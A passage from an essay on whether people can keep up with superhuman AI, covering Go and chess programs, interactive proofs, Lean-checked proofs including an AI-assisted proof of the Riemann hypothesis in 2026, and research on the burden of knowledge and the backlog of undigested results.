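Professionals have improved, but the programs remain far ahead. Lantz writes in *go lives* that the Go program FineArt wins about 90% of its fast, casual games against professionals. Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start in a serious match against KataGo. In one game, he used a long corner sequence that fills about a quarter of the board and leaves both sides roughly equal there. This preserved his advantage and left the program less of the game in which to overcome it.

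The programs have blind spots, and people can sometimes use what one program has found to beat another. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program whose moves a middling human player could have countered, but which beat KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too early. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned a different trick that a computer had discovered and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. He surrounded a large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board.

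Part of the programs' advantage comes from calculation that no person could be taught to do, since they examine thousands of positions before each move. But neural networks can now play chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. One of them plays much worse when the pieces start in shuffled positions, so it seems to rely heavily on familiar patterns, as human masters do. People could perhaps learn many of these patterns one at a time, but there may be far too many to learn them all in a career.

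The game evidence therefore suggests that strong players can learn some ideas that no person had found and use them in new positions. But each of the four grandmasters studied only three or four of AlphaZero's concepts, and afterwards they still missed 27 of the 51 puzzles.

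## Proofs that are checked but not understood

A computer can check a formal proof completely before anyone knows why the theorem is true. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI model proved it in 17 million lines of code, which no one has read in full.

### How a weak checker can trust a strong prover

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a far more powerful prover that may be lying. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave an example about graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other.

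If two graphs are the same, the prover can simply show the checker how to rename the points. It is harder to show that they differ, because two graphs of 30 points have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible renamings, far too many to try. The checker can do this instead:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
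4. She repeats this with new coin tosses until she is satisfied.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but a scrambled hexagon is still a single loop, so the prover can always tell which graph was scrambled. If both graphs were hexagons, a scrambled copy would be equally likely to come from either, and even the cleverest prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, and the chance of doing so 100 times in a row is less than one in 10^30.

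After 100 correct answers, the checker can be practically certain that the graphs differ, but she has no idea how. The prover has told her only the results of her own coin tosses, which she already knew. She could have written out the whole exchange herself, so a record of it would not convince anyone else.

The method works for much more than graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a weak checker can verify the answer to any question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer takes. One such question is whether White can force a win within a set number of moves on a very large chessboard. A superintelligence could convince a person that White can force a win without teaching her anything about how to play. But the claim has to be exact, so the method would not help with a question such as whether a new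 law would be fair.

### What Lean checks

Lean also lets people trust a prover they cannot follow, but it does so by having a small program, called the kernel, check every step. The kernel applies the same checks whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. Long proofs take a long time to check, but anyone can repeat the check on their own computer.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes one that made Lean appear to accept a tiny bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by checking the same proof with several kernels written by different people.

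They also need to know that Lean has checked the right thing. In December 2025 Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that there was no clear notion of "correctness" in Lean for a proof from an AI system or a crank. The following November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science, lists them:

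- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

A proof can pass all four tests and still mislead people about why a theorem holds. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026 and released a written proof and a Lean proof. The two did not correspond, so the Lean check did not verify the written proof that people were reading.

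### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers had argued about unreadable proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand, and that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that needed five colours. It follows that no map needs five. People could follow this strategy, but checking the arrangements took a computer about 1,200 hours.

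The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They normally accept a proof because they can survey it, meaning they can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed all of this one, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that computers are reliable. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose arguments are too long for other Martians to follow. They trust him so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

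In 1980 Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary mathematics also depends on evidence about reliability. Someone doing a long calculation by hand has to trust her memory and attention.

Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in 2005 using Coq, a system similar to Lean. People no longer had to trust programs that Appel and Haken had written for this one problem, because Coq's small, general-purpose kernel had checked the whole proof. This removed most of the remaining doubt that the theorem was true, but it did not give people a simpler explanation of why. In the decades after 1976, nobody found a proof short enough to check by hand.

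### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the primes can stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine these errors. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, called the critical line.

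Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), his Lean archive held 17,374,215 lines of code, spread over 175,187 files. In a short note of four pages that came with it, he wrote that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions, but the note did not contain the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and that it would be inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

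Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for months. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese business report, cites him as saying that he set the direction and Claude proposed the central device. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". When the proof came out, even the person who announced it understood only part of it.

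The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers had been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

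According to Huxiu, Claude wrote one of those two checkers, con-leche. That would be a serious weakness if nobody had used any others, because the same AI model would have helped write both the proof and the check. But Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran Lean's own kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, which checked all 1,484,729 items that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

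J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some conditions inside it were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) is an independent audit of that objection. A trivially true condition in the middle of a checked proof can make a step pointless, but it cannot make the conclusion false. Such a condition would matter in the statement of the theorem, but that statement comes from Mathlib.

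Buzzard, whose questions the communities had used, accepted that the theorem was proved but told a reporter: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nor is it clear whether the proof will earn the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered in 2000. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

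### How long the proof has to be

Alpöge announced that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many newspapers and magazines repeated the figure, and Forshaw was still using it on 4 December. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 23 November Alpöge called the figure a joke. He had let the document grow because he found big numbers funny, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

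Neither figure shows how long the proof has to be. The first theorem in the long version began with an explanation that a number other than one half must be greater or less than one half. Explaining every step at that level could make a simple proof very long.

The code has turned out to be much longer than necessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and six kernels had accepted it. In five days the proof had become about 229 times shorter. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) quotes the new version's notice, which calls it "a rewriting" of Alpöge's proof, so Sernau's group did more than delete unused code.

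Part of the original length also came from mathematics that people already knew. The archive builds directly only on Mathlib, so it had to include formal proofs of any published results that Mathlib lacked. Similarly, experts understand Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem well, but Anthropic's formal proof took 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. A very long Lean proof can therefore correspond to an argument that people can follow.

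A rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, seemed at first to show that the Riemann hypothesis could be proved in fewer than 1,000 pages. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a warning, because several people had found problems in the draft using AI models.

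About ninety people and their AI coding agents then worked through the draft in Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Justifying that step would therefore mean proving the hypothesis. Unless Masullo can find a way around it, the draft is not a proof and cannot show how short a proof could be. Landymore's article of 28 November compared its length with Alpöge's without mentioning these problems.

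### What people have explained so far

Mathematicians can already outline Alpöge and Claude's proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components. The argument starts with a weighted sum over the primes, minus the value one would expect. A zero off the critical line would make this difference swing unusually far from zero repeatedly.

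The proof shows that suitable combinations of these sums stay below a low ceiling throughout certain long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to a million, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually make the sum exceed that ceiling, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line, as Riemann knew, so there are none to the left either.

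The hard part is proving that the ceiling holds. The proof does this with theta lifts, an established method of turning one highly symmetrical function into another in a different space. It applies them in a chain whose length is about the square root of the numbers involved, so for numbers near a million it uses about a thousand lifts.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To prove a limit on how many solutions an equation could have in a finite number system, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians count repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody had a good way to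 do the same with whole numbers. In the new proof, each theta lift in the chain is the analogue of one of the repeats.

Number theorists can therefore state the main idea in terms they know, but they have not yet explained why the ceiling holds:

- On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it fully proves.
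- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account with Claude. McBurnett says it states exactly which steps it takes on trust.
- On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that follows Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It does not prove the central arithmetic bound.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has extended the proof's method to many other number systems, according to McBurnett, although its result still depends on three published theorems. If AI systems did most of the adapting, the extension is little evidence of what people understand, even though adapting a proof is normally a sign of understanding it.

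### AI results that people absorbed

People have understood other AI results from 2026 much faster. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point in the same space. It says that if such a map passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map will reverse it everywhere. An AI model called Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can check a counterexample by confirming that the map passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify, though brute force was very unlikely to have found it. His article also explains the example, which the calculation alone does not do.

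Claude had also produced an earlier result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, someone asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but found this result instead. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand it. The result appears to be the one in their August preprint, where they report that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line and are simple (not repeated). In 1989 Brian Conrey had proved that more than two-fifths lie on the line. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of the two-thirds result, from September, and a slightly stronger result by Knausgård, from October.

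In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using an Anthropic model that found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much less data a quantum computer can read than an ordinary one to answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Scott Aaronson, who helped formulate the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

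In October, OpenAI published a faster method of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that outside researchers have since proved again that the method works. OpenAI's proof that no method can do substantially better came out only on 24 November.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The paper constructs an operation on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument.

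| Result | What people had to read | How soon people took it in | Who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | One explicit map | By July 2026 | Tao |
| Two-thirds of the zeta zeros | A research paper | New proof the next month | Alpöge and Furman, then Lamzouri |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A proof that experts read in full | Within the month | Specialists in quantum computing |
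| Faster matrix multiplication | The published method | Under two months | Outside researchers |
| Invariant subspace problem | Five pages | Confirmed before release | Anthropic's researchers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines, then 76,000 | Main step still unexplained after two weeks | Several groups, with AI help |

The five-page paper is only days old, and checking an argument is easier than learning to use it elsewhere. Still, the table suggests that how easily people understand a result depends more on its form than on its importance. An explicit example or a short proof is much easier to understand than an argument that combines many fields.

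People can also shorten an AI result once they know it is true. For example, they simplified OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and the Lean project *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises a one-page disproof by Alpöge.

But these cases are not a fair sample, because people write about the results they understand. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most from a single prompt. When Buzzard posted his questions in November, nobody had yet run the last two of his tests on many of those results, let alone explained them.

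### Whether a proof must give people insight

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should expect a proof to be intelligible and shareable and to give people insight, not just certainty. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could learn those ideas and check the proof themselves rather than take anyone's word for it.

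De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are attractive. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but on the standard account, people can still rely on them because someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. Many mathematicians have therefore treated the formal proof as the ideal. Now that AI systems can produce formal proofs that nobody understands, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may need a different ideal. Their concern is close to Tymoczko's worry about Simon, but Tymoczko focused mainly on how people know that a theorem is true, while De Toffoli and Duede also care about what people learn from the proof.

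Teller's reply to Tymoczko applies here. If insight were part of the definition of a proof, Alpöge's archive would not be a proof today but might become one next year without any change to the code. It might also be a proof for a specialist but not for a student. It seems simpler to say that the archive is a proof and that mathematicians also want insight from it.

People don't have to take Alpöge's word for it, because anyone can run the check, and someone who distrusts the existing kernels can write another. Few people will do this, but few have worked through the classification of finite simple groups either. That proof takes up well over 10,000 pages, and most mathematicians who use it rely on specialists. But every part of the classification has people who understand it, which wasn't true of the Riemann proof when it came out.

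The proof is also useful to people who don't understand it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. They can now drop the assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee that it was always right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. The Lean proof supplies that guarantee, even to a programmer who has no idea why it holds.

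De Toffoli and Duede's case is better as an argument about what mathematicians should value. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they hoped a proof would teach them something. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Tao's comment from March that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between areas. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Torres reports that Aaronson thinks a Lean certificate is the strongest check available but expects distilling the ideas to take years.

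### Beyond us or badly written

Much of the evidence suggests that the Riemann proof was badly written. The code became more than 200 times shorter within a week. Alpöge has said he probably built many poor choices into the argument and expects much shorter ones. People write unreadable proofs too. Rute recalled twice seeing complete outsiders solve problems near his own field with proofs that nobody could read.

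The outline of the proof also uses concepts that people already have. Number theorists developed theta lifts and the other main tools, and Stepanov's argument is more than fifty years old. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In Yudkowsky's terms, this looks like an enormous structure built from human primitives. Claude may have found the proof because it knew more of those fields than any one person does, the advantage Wolfram expected larger minds to have.

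But it is not surprising that the outline looks familiar, because it is the part that people have explained. If the proof contains an idea that people cannot grasp, it is more likely to be in the main inequality. Rubinstein, Adriazola and Holtz have had only two weeks, and AI systems wrote much of some of the most detailed accounts. Even if nobody had made any progress, it would be too early to conclude that people cannot understand the inequality.

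Shorter code may not help people much. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need some of what the compact edition leaves out. Even 76,000 lines would fill roughly 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. A reader would also need to know the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses.

Paolo Ruffini had a similar problem in 1799, when he published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it, and it had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a complete proof in six pages. If number theorists can likewise prove the main inequality in a reasonable number of pages, using concepts they can teach to students, the original was only badly written. If they keep failing while AI systems easily adapt the method to new problems, that would be much better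 evidence that the systems are using ideas people cannot learn.

The four-colour theorem suggests there may be no short explanation. Appel and Haken's strategy is clear, and any one of their arrangements is manageable. The proof is long because there are so many arrangements and, as far as anyone knows, no single idea covers them all. The Riemann proof could be like this, with every part understandable to humans but no simple reason why the whole thing works.

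## Whether people could learn fast enough

People could fall behind a superintelligence even if they could learn every one of its ideas, because learning takes time. Scientists already have a mild form of this problem, since each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new.

### The burden of knowledge

People must learn what earlier researchers discovered before they can build on it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008).

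People can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with others who know the rest. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone switched fields less often over time, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. Among young inventors whose birth dates he could find, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, though these inventors were not a random sample.

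Fields that built on a larger number of earlier patents had bigger teams and narrower specialists, but people in almost every field started inventing at about 29. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same reward, fewer people would enter it. People who enter a field with more to learn therefore learn a smaller part of it.

Teams may also have grown because communication became cheaper or equipment became more expensive. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate the effect of accumulated knowledge from these other causes. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation and were far ahead in some subfields, so after 1990 mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn in those subfields than in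 others.

Agrawal and his co-authors left out papers with Soviet authors and compared the 20 years before 1990 with the 20 years after. The average team grew from 1.34 to 1.78 authors in subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 where they had been weak. Mathematicians in the first set of subfields also specialised more and cited more Soviet work. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals. Few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain the pattern.

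The sudden arrival of so much mathematics did not lead to a boom. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Americans whose research overlapped with that of Soviet immigrants became less productive. The immigrants made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

It is less clear that the burden of knowledge is slowing science as a whole. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *Against the burden of knowledge*, Maxwell Tabarrok agrees that something is getting harder but replies that wasteful scientific institutions could be the cause. New theories can also remove the need to learn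 old ones. Astronomy students, for example, no longer have to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles.

*Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with many first-time authors are more likely to produce disruptive work, which later papers cite without citing what came before it. This suggests that years of study are not always an advantage. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists a study of 2.3 million scientists in which the share of generalists fell from 55% to 40%, and teams of generalists were more likely to write disruptive papers. Both findings are correlations, and people who choose unusual projects may attract beginners and generalists.

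The evidence that people specialise more as knowledge grows is much stronger than the evidence that they are running out of time to learn. The age at which people start inventing has also risen slowly. At the rate Jones measured, it would rise by less than seven years over a century.

AI-written mathematics is growing much faster than that. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) cites a count in which the share of new mathematics preprints that disclosed a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August.

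### From a proof to a textbook

Finding a proof is only the beginning. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes five stages that turn an open problem into part of mathematics:

1. **Generation.** Someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** Someone establishes that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. **Acceptance.** Other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work.
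5. **Canonicalization.** Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof, connect it to related results and teach it to students.

AI has sped up the first two stages most, although verification still needs people. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two releases from OpenAI. In May 2026 the company announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. On the same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a short version of the proof that they had checked and digested, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They must have seen the proof before the announcement, so checking and digesting it took longer than a day.

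In August OpenAI published ten more results, all with Lean proofs. One was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about operator algebras. Four weeks later mathematicians were still arguing over whether the formal version matched the intended meaning. The statement they had to check was only 223 lines long, but it included 22 definitions of its own, and few people know both Lean and this branch of mathematics well enough to compare those definitions with the usual ones. The two cases show that a computer can check a proof in hours, while confirming what it proves can take much longer and depend on a handful of people. Two cases don't establish a trend, though, and four weeks is not long to wait for a verdict on an old conjecture.

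Tao thinks AI has a mixed record at the third stage. Its spelling and grammar are nearly perfect, but it often spends pages on trivial steps and hurries through the most original part. Li and colleagues found that AI and human proofs of Euclid's propositions were more likely to differ when the proof was more complex, so readers may find AI proofs least familiar when they most need help.

Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. When a human author finds a step difficult, she tends to write an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know to slow down. An AI system may make every step look equally easy. As a young man, Tao struggled with Jean Bourgain's papers and covered one in frustrated notes, but by working through the papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought.

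The fourth stage depends on referees, who are mostly unpaid, and on mathematicians choosing to use the result. Authors can write more clearly, but neither they nor an AI system can understand the result on other people's behalf.

Tao expects the fifth stage to be the slowest because it requires broad agreement about the best way to understand a subject. He also considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully worked out the theory behind them, and AI systems themselves learned from textbooks and papers that came out of this process. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example from his own work. He released what he considers his brightest idea only as a preprint. Its real innovation was the language that made the main theorem possible, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. That language later appeared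 in a 700-page book.

Speeding up one stage of research moves the backlog to the next. Suppose AI systems prove a hundred theorems a day and Lean checks them all, but people can explain only one a day. The other 99 wait for an explanation. If AI systems learn to explain them too, the papers wait for referees. Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". The main database of Erdős's problems already contains dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

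Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This would protect journals, but it would not reduce the number of proofs that AI systems produce, so proofs waiting to be understood would accumulate outside the journals.

### A simple model of the backlog

If *a* new results arrive each month and people digest *d* of them, the backlog grows by *a* − *d* each month. This assumes that both rates are constant, that every result takes the same effort and that none depends on another. If 100 results arrive each month and people digest 20, 960 are waiting after a year. People who took them in order would need another four years to reach the newest.

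Kallel and El Louadi use a similar model to argue that the two rates no longer rise together. When people wrote all the proofs, the same people produced the results and read them, so a growing field had more results and more readers. Now *a* depends on computing budgets. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on computing for each of its August problems, so $1 million would pay for more than 500 results of that kind, if failed attempts cost nothing extra. But the number of experts who can read them changes slowly.

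If AI also speeds up digestion, the effect depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose a result takes ten hours to digest, including six spent finding references and filling in routine steps. If AI did those six hours of work instantly, people would digest 2.5 times as many results, but to keep up they would still have to cut the remaining four hours to two. If AI made both discovery and digestion ten times faster, people would digest the same share of results as before, but the backlog would grow ten times faster.

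| Case | Arrive each month | Digested each month | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 100 | 20 | 960 |
| AI does six of the ten hours | 100 | 50 | 600 |
| AI makes both ten times faster | 1,000 | 200 | 9,600 |
| People need only two hours | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In all these cases, people learn at least as much each month as they did without AI. They fall behind only in the sense that they understand a smaller share of existing knowledge.

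If people digest only the most important results, they may miss a much smaller share of the value than of the results. Suppose the second most important result is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best 20 of 100 results carry 69% of the total value. If 1,000 results arrive and people still digest only 20, they get 48% of the value from 2% of the results.

People first have to find the right 20 results. If deciding whether a result matters takes only a hundredth as long as digesting it, sorting through 1,000 results takes half of everyone's time. AI systems could do the sorting, but then people would depend on them to judge what is important. Early judgements can also be wrong. A reader who judged Bessis's preprint by its theorems might have missed the definitions.

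**If new results depend on undigested ones**, choosing carefully helps much less. In the worst case, each result builds on two earlier ones that nobody has digested, and no two results share any of this background. A person who wants to understand a result ten layers up must first learn 2,046 others, which would take more than eight years at 20 a month. Results in real subjects share much of their background, so the number would usually be far smaller. Mathematicians can also find a new route that skips several layers.

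Whether people could keep up depends partly on whether the material they haven't learned consists of theorems or definitions. A mathematician can use a theorem without knowing its proof if she trusts that someone or something has checked it, but she has to know what its terms mean. A million unread proofs in familiar terms would therefore shut people out less than a few thousand unfamiliar definitions that build on one another. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first case, since the AI proofs of 2026 mainly use concepts that people already had.

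*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) asks what will happen when AI systems build increasingly on their own undigested results. It compares the possible outcome to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists study an alien ocean for decades and fill an academic discipline with competing theories, but largely fail to understand the ocean.

### AI as a teacher

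A good AI tutor could raise *d*. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The median student learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in about 49 minutes instead of 60. If mathematicians learned new research that much faster, they would digest about 2.5 times as many results, or 50 a month in the model.

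Using AI can also make people learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who had an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints teachers had helped to design avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

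Both studies used versions of GPT-4, and today's models may teach much better. The bigger problem with applying these results to research is that human experts already understood the material being taught. The researchers gave the Harvard tutor worked solutions, and they gave the better tutor in the Turkish study advice from teachers. When an AI produces a new proof, perhaps nobody yet knows how best to explain it or which mistakes learners tend to make.

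Some evidence suggests that AI can write acceptable explanations without this help. Tao reports that in the second batch of the First Proof project, experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems on both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one AI system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Mathematicians had already solved all ten problems, so the solutions were probably of a manageable size.

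Weinreich (2026) argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that AI exposition cannot replace the understanding people gain by writing mathematics themselves. He compares people who pass on proofs that AI has written and digested to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich's example is Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. Tao said that part of this explanation came from an AI system.

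The comparison fits if a mathematician only forwards the text. But people have always learned most of their mathematics from explanations someone else wrote, and they test themselves with exercises and questions. A novice who studied the grandmasters' moves between games would learn some chess. Weinreich himself proposes that journals reward people for digesting results by letting anyone who shows they thoroughly understand a paper become one of its co-owners, even after publication. He says this digesting would take immense amounts of time, because explaining one paper in full often fills a graduate course.

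### Dividing the work

A community can understand more than any one of its members can. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Tao imagines "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split up complex tasks and people keep the creative parts.

Adding people has diminishing returns, because they also have to learn from one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this with a row of numbered steps. Each researcher acts once per unit of time on average. If she is at the front, the furthest step anyone has reached, she moves one step beyond it. Otherwise she catches up to the front. In a community of *N* researchers, the front advances by about √(2*N*/π) steps per unit of time.

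By this formula, 100 researchers advance about eight steps per unit of time and 10,000 advance about 80, so a hundred times as many people make only ten times as much progress. In the larger community, less than 1% of what researchers do is new and the rest is catching up. The model makes catching up too easy, since a researcher who is 80 steps behind can do it in a single action. But it also overstates how much catching up is needed, because everyone in it has to follow the same path, while real researchers can work on different subjects and ignore most of what their colleagues do.

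Specialists can also trust one another's results. Cosme Llópez proposes software that would let research groups keep shared records of what people and AI agents have discussed and proved, with a permanent address for every message and result. This would help them find what somebody already understands. But he says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. A division of labour works when someone understands each part, but if there are many more parts than people, some parts will have nobody who understands them.

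### Changing the learner

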